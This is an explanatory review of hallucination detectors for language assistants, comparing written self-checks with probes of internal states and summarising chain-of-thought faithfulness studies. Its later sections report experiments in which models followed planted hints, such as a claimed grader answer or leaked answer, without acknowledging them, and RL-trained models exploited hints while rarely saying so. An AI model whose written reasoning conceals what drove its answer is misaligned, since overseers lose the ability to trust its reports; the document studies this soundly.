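# Detecting hallucinations in language assistants by written reasoning and by internal signals, and why the verdicts are hard to interpret

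## What a hallucination detector does and what the two families read

A language assistant is a chat program that runs on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. In research on such models, a hallucination is a statement that the model presents as sound but that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. Readers can't recognize a hallucination from the wording, because a wrong date appears in the same fluent prose as a right one. A hallucination detector scores how likely an answer, or part of it, is to be a hallucination.

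Hallucination detectors come in several families, including written self-checks and parameter-based methods. In a written self-check, a model reasons in free text about whether an answer is true and then states a verdict. A parameter-based method computes a score from quantities inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each word. Critics describe both as hard to interpret and inconsistent, but these criticisms cover at least four different faults, and a detector can have one without another.

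### False, or only unsupported

The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted as models have changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage in a summary that the document does not support, even if the passage is true. As models grew more capable, the term came to cover factual errors as well. These last two senses can conflict. In an example from the paper, a text given to the model says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. The answer is true, but it counts as a hallucination in the summarisation sense because it contradicts the text.

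They propose that anyone who measures hallucination should first name the reference used to decide what is true (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which source wins in a conflict. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Strictly applied, this definition treats a claim that the reference doesn't cover as unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination, although the summarisation researchers wanted to count it.

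The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the source and extrinsic when it adds something that cannot be confirmed from the source. Other schemes divide hallucinations into errors of factuality and errors of faithfulness to the prompt or source. These schemes overlap, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes as a sign that the field has not settled its categories.

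For detection, the practical question is which test decides that an answer counts as a hallucination. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write both tests out formally. Let $R$ be the reference answers that come with a question. An answer fails the test of support if it contains any claim $c$ that $R$ does not back up ($R \not\models c$). It fails the test of fact only if it contains a claim that $R$ contradicts ($R \models \neg c$), or a specific, checkable claim that is untrue. Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the reference reads "Jane Austen":

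| Answer | Fails the test of support | Fails the test of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | no | no |
| Charles Dickens | yes | yes |
| Jane Austen, who published it in 1913 | yes | yes |
| Jane Austen, who published it in 1813 | yes | no |

The tests give different verdicts only on the last answer, but such answers are common because assistants often elaborate. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small open models and had a person label each one for factual correctness, using outside sources where the reference did not settle the matter. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (a κ of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The researchers then gave seven language models the same labelling task. When prompted to check whether answers were supported, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the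 human annotator had passed. When prompted to look for contradictions and false specifics, it flagged 76 of them, but the number of hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 84 false alarms to 54, so the two models evidently interpreted the first prompt differently. Valjakka and colleagues point out that all of these count as errors only under the factual test. An annotator who applied the support test might well have agreed with GPT-5.4 more often.

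*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the term further, to true statements that a model reaches through flawed reasoning or without grounds in its training data. A benchmark that compares final answers with references cannot detect these cases, because the answers are correct.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks 16 detectors, defines a detector as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 0 if the answer is truthful and 1 if it is a hallucination. In practice, each detector returns a score, and whoever runs it picks a threshold and flags answers that score above it.

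Suppose three correct answers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two hallucinations score 0.4 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 catches one hallucination, misses the other and raises one false alarm. At 0.35 the detector catches both hallucinations, with the same false alarm. At 0.7 the false alarm goes away, but so does the hallucination at 0.4. Two detectors with different thresholds are therefore hard to compare, and researchers usually report a figure that needs no threshold: AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random hallucination scores above a random correct answer,

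$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{hallucination}} > s_{\text{correct}}),$$

with a tie counting as half. In the example there are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs to compare. The hallucination at 0.9 scores above all three correct answers. The one at 0.4 scores above 0.1 and 0.3 but below 0.6. That makes 5 well-ordered pairs out of 6, an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare hallucinations are. Suppose that, at its chosen threshold, a detector flags 80 percent of hallucinations and 20 percent of correct answers. If 5 answers in 100 are hallucinations, it flags 4 of those and 19 correct answers, so more than 80 percent of its flags are false.

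Errors in the labels also affect the AUROC. In OpenHalDet the labels come from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which compares each answer with the references. Valjakka and colleagues list earlier detector papers that called an answer correct if it shared enough words with the reference. An AUROC based on such labels measures agreement with the labelling rule, and GPT-5.4's drop from 381 false alarms to 76 gives an idea of how much two reasonable-looking rules can differ.

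AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. It therefore does not measure calibration, which is whether the scores work as probabilities. If a detector is calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are hallucinations. A separate measure, calibration error, is the average gap between the score and the actual share of hallucinations across groups of answers with similar scores.

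### What there is to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The layers compute hidden states using weights, also called parameters, which are numbers learned in training that stay fixed afterward, while the hidden states change with the input. Hidden states are a kind of activation, the general term for a value that a network computes as it runs. Layers also contain attention, which sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

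A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes in ordinary language before its answer or verdict. The model generates these tokens the same way it generates any others, and nothing about that process guarantees that the written steps describe the computation that led to the verdict.

Li and colleagues sort the detectors in OpenHalDet by how much of all this they need. Black-box detectors need only text. Gray-box detectors need token probabilities as well, and white-box detectors need hidden states or attention. A written self-check can run as a black box, so it works on a commercial assistant that a user can reach only over the internet. Parameter-based methods need gray-box or white-box access. Some apply a fixed formula, which gives an internal score, and others train a small classifier on hidden states, which goes by the name of a probe. (A further group of black-box methods asks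 the same question several times and compares the answers. It belongs to neither family.)

Detectors with more access to the model were not reliably more accurate. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, detectors at each of the three levels of access had an average AUROC of 0.66 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Individual methods differed much more, with one white-box detector scoring 0.75 on that model and another 0.57.

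Papers differ in how they group some methods. In a technique called P(True), a model assesses its own answer. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) classifies it as prompt-based, while OpenHalDet classifies a similar self-evaluation method as gray-box because its score is the probability the model gives the word "False". Such a method is parameter-based even though it uses a prompt, because it writes no reasoning and needs access to probabilities.

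### How loose "parameter-based" is

Although parameters are weights, most methods under this label read the activations that the weights produce, not the weights themselves. For instance, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and detects hallucinations from its hidden states.

Other researchers do change the weights, and turn a whole model into a detector. For example, *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), which deals with questions about satellite and aerial images, starts from Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. It trains the model on worked diagnoses of hallucinations, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The finished detector writes a verdict, a category and an explanation, so it belongs partly to both families.

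Few methods analyse a model's weights. *HARP* (2025), which introduces a detector that reads hidden states, describes studies that decompose weight matrices to characterise the parts of a model that handle attention. It criticises these studies for staying at the level of structure and offering little that a person could interpret. That criticism applies to weight analysis, whereas probes on hidden states have different difficulties, so calling parameter-based methods uninterpretable is unclear unless the type of method is specified.

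### Four complaints under two names

"Hard to interpret" can mean that a verdict comes with no readable reason. A probe that returns 0.87 for a paragraph tells a user to doubt it, but not which claim to doubt or why. It can also mean that a reason is there but is not the real one. An explanation is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the verdict, and merely plausible if it only sounds right. (This use of "faithful" has nothing to do with an answer's faithfulness to its source.)

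Confusing the two makes sources seem to contradict each other. *HalluClean* (2025), a framework that has a model plan and write out its checks, describes the resulting reasoning traces as transparent and interpretable. The software project vLLM (2025), in a blog post about its own detector, rates language models as judges low on explainability and calls GPT-4 in that role a black box. Both can be right, because a judge can write readable reasons while the process behind its verdict stays hidden. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) warns that models asked for supporting evidence can fabricate plausible evidence. Training does not automatically make explanations reflect how the verdict was reached. In the remote-sensing detector, the reinforcement stage rewards a valid format, a correct verdict, correct labels and brevity, but none of these rewards depends on whether the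 explanation gives the true grounds for the verdict.

Faithfulness is also hard to test. Alansari and Luqman observe that there is no agreed correct explanation of why a model hallucinated in a given case, so there is no reference to check an explanation against. They add that explanations close to the model's internal mechanism tend to be too technical for most users, while simpler ones may leave out key steps.

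"Inconsistent" also has two meanings. In the first, a detector lacks verdict consistency if its verdict on the same case changes when someone reruns or rewords the check. vLLM lists this among the faults of language-model judges, though its post also advertises an alternative to them. Valjakka and colleagues found no detectable change in the judge GPT-5-mini's agreement with human labels when they altered only the structure of its prompt and kept the criterion fixed. Agreement changed a good deal when they altered the criterion. If rewording changes the criterion, a different verdict is not evidence that the detector is unstable. A detector can also be consistent without being accurate, for example if it flags every answer.

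The other meaning is a failure to transfer, where a detector that works on one dataset, domain or model does badly on another. A probe with fixed weights always gives the same score for the same hidden states, so it can pass any rerun test and still fail to transfer. Mrykhin and Malykh found that their probes carried over between models, but that robust transfer across substantially different datasets remained difficult. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes detectors that need labelled training data as effective but often poor at generalising. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (Song, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that checks on written reasoning do badly on fact-heavy questions, where nothing grounds the reasoning, while probes of internal states do badly on mathematics, where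 a model can be confident and wrong.

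## Checking an answer by written reasoning

In a written self-check, the model often has to judge an answer it wrote itself, using the same weights that produced any error. The check can still work because recalling a fact and recognising one are different tasks, and language models are often better at recognising. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured the difference in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models. They asked for facts such as the final score of a basketball game, then asked the same model to judge the correct score and a corrupted one. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting recalled the score half the time. It accepted 80 percent of the correct scores and rejected 88 percent of the corrupted ones.

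Suppose two people disagree about one of these scores and one of them is right. If the model's judgements of the two claims are independent, it accepts the right score and rejects the wrong one with probability 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70, and does the reverse with probability 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.02. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. Checking both claims settles most disputes correctly, whereas asking the model for the score would give the right answer only about half the time.

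The advantage depends on how much the training data covers a fact. Davidson and colleagues trained small open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to verify each fact before they could produce it. With real facts, the models did well at both tasks on widely repeated facts and badly at both on the most obscure, so self-checking helps most with facts in between. It is also weak on facts that change. When the researchers retrained the small models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a check by such a model would pass an outdated answer.

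The wrong answers in these tests came from the researchers. A model's own errors are probably harder for it to reject, because it assigned them a high probability when it generated them.

### The single-pass check

The simplest procedure uses one prompt. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) gave a model ten worked examples and a sentence, asked "Does the input contain misinformation?" and told it to think step by step before answering. The model divided the sentence into parts, commented on each and ended with a yes or no, which a program read as the verdict. In about 1 percent of cases or fewer, the model gave some other answer, such as "unclear", and the researchers counted that as a detection.

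Take an invented answer about the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869: "The Suez Canal connects the Mediterranean Sea with the Red Sea. It opened to ships in 1896." A successful check would read roughly as follows:

> 1. "Connects the Mediterranean Sea with the Red Sea": this part is accurate.
> 2. "Opened to ships in 1896": this part is inaccurate. The canal opened in 1869.
>
> Answer: yes

The reasoning lets the model write down the date it has stored before giving a verdict, so that both dates are in the text for comparison. Kadotani and colleagues describe this as extracting knowledge from the parameters. Without the reasoning, the model would have to produce "yes" or "no" immediately after reading the answer. The check fails if the model comments on the second part that 1896 is accurate, and the prompt makes that mistake easier because it already contains 1896.

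To measure detection rates they used T-REx, a dataset that links sentences from Wikipedia to facts stored as a subject, a relation and an object. A model paraphrased each of 26,803 sentences, then made a false version by replacing one keyword with something plausible, for instance turning a musician from Scotland into one from Ireland. The same model then judged all the sentences, half of them true and half false. (For Llama 3.1 the researchers used a smaller sample.)

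| Model | False sentences detected, no reasoning | False sentences detected, with reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 59.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 52.4% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 78.9% |

Reasoning more than doubled the detection rate of the two OpenAI models, but it also caused more false alarms. Going by the published figures, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged about 4 percent of true sentences without reasoning and about 11 percent with it. In one false alarm, the model flagged a sentence that gave the Dodge Nitro's run as the 2007 to 2012 model years, on the grounds that production ran from 2006 to 2011.

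Results also varied widely by topic. On geography and companies, reasoning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's detection rate from 40 to 80 percent and its accuracy from 69 to 86 percent. On people and entertainment, the detection rate rose from 9 to 32 percent, but accuracy fell from 52.5 to 22 percent, far below the 50 percent that guessing would give. The model must therefore have flagged nearly nine out of ten true sentences. Kadotani and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to how much the model knows, and they found higher detection rates for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more views (a rank correlation of 0.57). A lack of knowledge would explain missed errors, but it is less clear why it would cause so many false alarms, and they do not explain this.

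The paper reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 58.2 percent of "its own hallucinations", but that term is generous because the model was instructed to write the false sentences. To test whether these resemble natural errors, the researchers blanked out the changed keyword and had the model fill the gap. When the model filled it wrongly, it chose the planted word about 3 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent by chance. This shows some resemblance, but nearly all of the model's spontaneous errors differed from the planted ones.

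Newer models may gain less from extra reasoning. Davidson and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting did not meaningfully change overall verification accuracy in GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3, though it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements. This is compatible with the result from Kadotani and colleagues, who compared some reasoning with none, whereas Davidson and colleagues compared lower and higher settings. Together, the two experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from writing down the relevant fact at all.

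### Asking for a probability

A yes-or-no verdict can't rank answers by how doubtful they are. One remedy is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model writes this number as text, so unlike P(True), this method doesn't need access to token probabilities.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tried this with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on answers that came mostly from other models. Each prompt defined one type of hallucination, and the model returned a verdict and a probability for each of the two labels, without an explanation. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of sound answers passed. Guessing would score 50 percent. The model scored 81.6 percent on claims that contradict known facts, 82.1 percent on fabricated claims and 77.1 percent on answers that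 contradict themselves.

These averages can hide a large difference between the two kinds of error. On answers that had to agree with a supplied source, gpt-6-sol missed only 5.9 percent of the hallucinations but flagged 28.8 percent of the sound answers. Raising the threshold is an unreliable fix because the stated probabilities are poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues found the GPT-6 models overconfident. If a model is right less than 95 percent of the time when it gives a probability of 0.95, a threshold of 0.95 lets through more mistakes than that figure implies.

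The scores also depend on the dataset. On the set of factual errors that GPT-4o had inserted, every judge did 12 to 18 points better on fabrications than on contradictions. There was no consistent gap on the other set, in which people had marked factual errors in ordinary model answers.

### Comparing each sentence with other answers

An early alternative was to check an answer against other answers from the same model. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model that knows a fact will repeat it each time someone asks, while invented details will vary. They proposed several ways to compare the answers, most of which involve no prompt to a judge. The most accurate version, SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, has a language model make the comparison:

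1. Ask the original question another $N$ times, with randomness switched on, and keep the answers as samples.
2. Take one sentence of the answer under test and one sample. Show both to a model and ask "Is the sentence supported by the context above?", with yes or no as the permitted replies.
3. Score a yes as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. Repeat for every sample and average the scores.

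For sentence $i$, with $x_i^n$ as the score against sample $n$, the result is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n.$$

If 17 of 20 samples date the opening of the Suez Canal to 1869 and 3 date it to 1896, a sentence giving the false date, 1896, should get 17 noes and 3 yeses, a score of 0.85. This is a test of support, in the previous section's terms, with the samples as the reference. A true detail that most samples leave out will also score high, and a false date that appears in all 20 will score 0.

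Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia articles, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which summarises how often the detector's flags are correct as it catches more of the errors. Unlike with AUROC, the score for random guessing depends on the share of errors in the data, and here it is 73 out of 100. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities.

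The judge in this procedure answers only yes or no. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) added a chain of thought to the same question and tested it on the same passages (the WikiBio dataset). The table gives AUC-PR for finding sentences with errors. For Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the figures without reasoning come from the original SelfCheckGPT method.

| Model that judges support | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
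|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.4 | 90.6 |

Three of the models gained less than a point and GPT-3.5 did worse, though its two figures come from separate studies and may reflect other differences. Muhammed and colleagues present the result with Llama 3.1 as outstanding, but the model did almost as well without written reasoning. The results probably differ from those of the single-pass check because the judge here doesn't need to recall when the canal opened. It only has to check whether two texts agree, which models can do without writing anything down first. On a second dataset, made up of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o improved slightly with reasoning and Llama 3.1 got worse.

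Taking more samples makes the average steadier but doesn't correct an error that recurs in every sample. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when models repeatedly scored their own solutions to maths, coding and puzzle problems. The rankings became more stable, but some wrong solutions consistently stayed above right ones. An outside reference helps more. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and the human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

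The method also takes a lot of computation. With 20 samples and about eight sentences per passage, checking one passage requires about 160 judgements. Using four samples worked nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.76.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model question its own draft and rewrite it. In the version that keeps the steps most separate, the answer about the Suez Canal would go through four of them:

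1. Draft. The model answers the user as usual and gives the date as 1896.
2. Plan. A new prompt shows the model the user's question and the draft, and asks for questions that would test the draft's claims. The model writes "Which seas does the Suez Canal connect?" and "When did the Suez Canal open?"
3. Answer. The model gets each question in a prompt of its own, without the draft or the other question. It writes "the Mediterranean Sea and the Red Sea" to one and "1869" to the other.
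4. Revise. A last prompt shows the draft together with the questions and answers, which it introduces as coming "from another source". The model rewrites the draft with the date 1869.

The procedure produces a better answer but doesn't give a verdict. To get one, the researchers added a step before the revision in which the model compares one claim from the draft with the matching answer and labels the claim consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent. In the example, it would label the date inconsistent, and a detector could then flag the second sentence.

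Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried a joint version, in which the model writes the questions and their answers in a single pass, with the draft still in its context. This takes less computation but undermines the check, because a language model tends to repeat what the preceding text contains. If $q$ is the question about the date, $d$ the draft and $a$ the answer, the joint version draws $a$ from $P(a \mid q, d)$ and the separated version draws it from $P(a \mid q)$. Because $d$ contains the words "opened to ships in 1896", the first distribution is likely to give 1896 more weight than the second. The model may then confirm its own error even though it would have given the right date if asked without the draft.

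Their experiments with Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, fit this account. In one task, the model had to list people who matched a description, such as politicians born in Boston. Only about 17 percent of the names it listed were right, but when the researchers asked about each person individually, it answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly. The joint version raised the share of correct names from 17 to 29 percent. A version that hid the draft but put all the questions in one prompt reached 36 percent, and full separation, with each question in its own prompt, reached 32 percent. Hiding the draft clearly helped, but separating the questions did not help on this task and barely helped on a harder one.

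On short biographies, the share of claims that an automatic fact-checker could support rose from 56 percent in the drafts to 61 percent with the joint version, 64 percent with full separation and 71 percent with the extra comparison. Some information was lost, however. The average number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3, and in the list task the best version removed more than three quarters of the wrong names but also about a third of the right ones.

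A verification question that states the draft's claim can also lead the model to agree with it. The 2023 version of ChatGPT, when asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, correctly answered July 29, 1957. When asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957, it said yes. On the harder list task, open questions gave a precision of 22 percent and yes-or-no questions 19 percent. The single-pass check has the same weakness because it has to show the model the claim. GPT-5.4's 88 percent rejection rate for corrupted scores suggests that recent models are less prone to agree with claims they are shown, though that test used different facts.

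Even when the draft is hidden, the model answers the checking question with the same weights that produced the error. If training has left it with 1896 as the most likely date, it will answer 1896 again and the check will miss the error. If it answers 1870, the comparison will correctly flag the draft, but the revision will replace one false date with another. Dhuliawala and colleagues accept that the model's knowledge limits how well the method can work, and suggest letting the model look up the answers in a search engine.

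### What the user gets

All of these checks can run without access to the model's internals, and none needs labelled hallucinations to train a detector, although some of the prompts include a few worked examples.

The checks differ in what they give a person to read. A stated probability is only a number. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt gives a number for each sentence, plus a set of samples that someone could search for disagreements. The single-pass check produces a statement of which part of the answer is wrong, usually with a correction, and Chain-of-Verification produces a list of questions with short answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that seeing this list can help users understand the revision, but that the method generates more text.

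Such a reason is useful whether or not it led the model to its verdict. A reader can look up a claim such as "The canal opened in 1869." In the Dodge Nitro case, a reader of the objection can see that the model compared production dates with model years, and can dismiss the false alarm.

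## Whether the written reasoning explains the verdict, and whether the verdict repeats

The actual basis for a verdict matters to anyone who relies on the verdict without checking the written reason, or who wants to predict where a detector will fail.

In a written self-check, the model draws its reasoning $c$ from $P(c \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, including the answer being checked, and its verdict $v$ from $P(v \mid x, c)$. Because $x$ is still in the context, the verdict can depend on the reasoning, directly on the prompt, or on both. Suppose the model writes "The canal opened in 1869" and then rejects an answer that gives 1896. We can't tell from this output whether the written date decided the verdict. The model may already have computed that 1896 was wrong while processing the prompt, in which case it would have rejected the answer whatever it wrote.

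To try to tell these cases apart, researchers either change the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer, or change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. Most of these experiments used multiple-choice, exam-style questions rather than hallucination checks, so their results apply to detectors only by analogy.

### Planting a hint in the prompt

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter, a pattern unrelated to the questions' content. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options. When the pattern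 pointed to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed arguments for it.

A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic of the design. If a question could affect the answer only through the written reasoning, anything in the question that changed the answer would have to appear in the reasoning. The letter pattern changed the answer but did not appear there, so some of its influence must have bypassed the written reasoning.

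Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave more explicit hints to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and the open model DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent of the time. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in under 2 percent of cases.

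Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 open models and 498 questions, in four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, chosen at random.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Have a grader decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The answer followed the hint in 10,276 cases, not counting a hint that only moved the options around. Young graded these cases in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed any case without a match to a panel of three language models.

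| Hint | Answers that followed it | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In a previous conversation" the model chose this option | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
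| Someone found this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 percent with the first grader and 82.6 percent with the second. The first grader's rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and had no clear relation to model size. The results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For example, if the reasoning mentions the professor in the hint but argues for the option on other grounds, a word search would count it as an acknowledgement, but a grader that checks whether the argument depends on the professor may not. This uncertainty also affects comparisons between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in this study and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to this study's more explicit hints and broader criterion, and to possible updates to the model.

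Of the five hints, the one about a previous conversation most resembles a self-check, in which a model judges something it wrote earlier. This hint swayed the fewest answers, but when it did sway one, the reasoning was least likely to mention it. If a model passes an answer partly because it wrote the answer, its written check may well not mention that either. This is an extrapolation, and many self-check prompts don't tell the model who wrote the answer.

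Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter reply, and a user who sees only the reply would miss most of the acknowledgements. In a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the working texts but only 28.6 percent of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

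In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the prompt the same and changed the reasoning. They had a large assistant model answer multiple-choice questions from eight datasets with a chain of thought. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

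In the canal example, a cut would remove "The canal opened in 1869", and a corruption would change it to "The canal opened in 1896". After the corruption, a verdict that depends on the written date should switch, because the false answer now agrees with the reasoning. If the verdict stays the same, the sentence was not necessary for it.

The researchers summarised each test as an area, which is roughly the share of answers that differ from the original, averaged over the places where they made the cut or the change. A value of 0 means the answer never changed.

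| Dataset | Cutting | Adding a mistake | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On TruthfulQA, the task closest to fact-checking, the model usually gave the same answer even when most of its reasoning was missing. Accuracy still rose from 59 percent without reasoning to 63 percent with it. The reasoning affected the answer much more on algebra, where the model could not easily reach the answer without working it out.

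Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the extra computing time alone explained the gain in accuracy, and found that it did not. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. Larger and more capable models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tests whether this holds more widely, and notes that the result came from a single family of proprietary models, in which a mid-sized model scored best.

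These tests measure whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning, not whether the reasoning is faithful. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still describe the real grounds, and that reasoning that does affect the answer can leave out important grounds. A model may also have several internal routes to the same verdict, so it can still reach that verdict by another route when the reasoning is cut. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object more broadly that such tests compare outputs with other outputs and don't observe the model's internal workings, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) repeats this objection.

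*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts reasoning steps at different positions and tracks how the model's hidden states change. It includes only syntax, logic and arithmetic problems where the model's final answer was correct. For a hallucination detector, the wrong verdicts would be at least as interesting to study.

The form of the reasoning also affects how much the final answer depends on it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models split a question into smaller ones and answered those first. Corrupting these smaller questions and answers changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought. Chain-of-Verification also works through separate questions and may benefit in the same way, but the experiment did not involve hallucination checks.

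### Barez and colleagues, and two replies

Barez and colleagues draw on such experiments to argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They consider a chain faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer causally depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. The first condition goes beyond the definition of faithfulness used so far, because an accurate report of bad reasoning would fail it. For example, a model that rejects a true sentence because it has confused production dates with model years may be reporting its reasons accurately.

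A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal computation found a route that worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, alongside features that did the addition. Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In another case, a model wrote that the long side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct value of 13 in a later step without comment, so anyone who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer.

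Their explanation is that a model processes information in many components in parallel, whereas text presents one step after another, so a written chain can describe at most part of the process. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models. They also estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought treat the chains as a way to interpret models. They consider written reasoning useful for communication and don't recommend giving it up, but they want researchers to verify it with causal tests before relying on it.

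Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small open models, whose reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80 percent of the cases where it changed the answer. When they replaced the whole chain with three dots in those same cases, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, and up to 60 percent in one, so the chains had influenced a fair number of the answers that the hint test counted as unfaithful. A further analysis indicated that a chain can pass on part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

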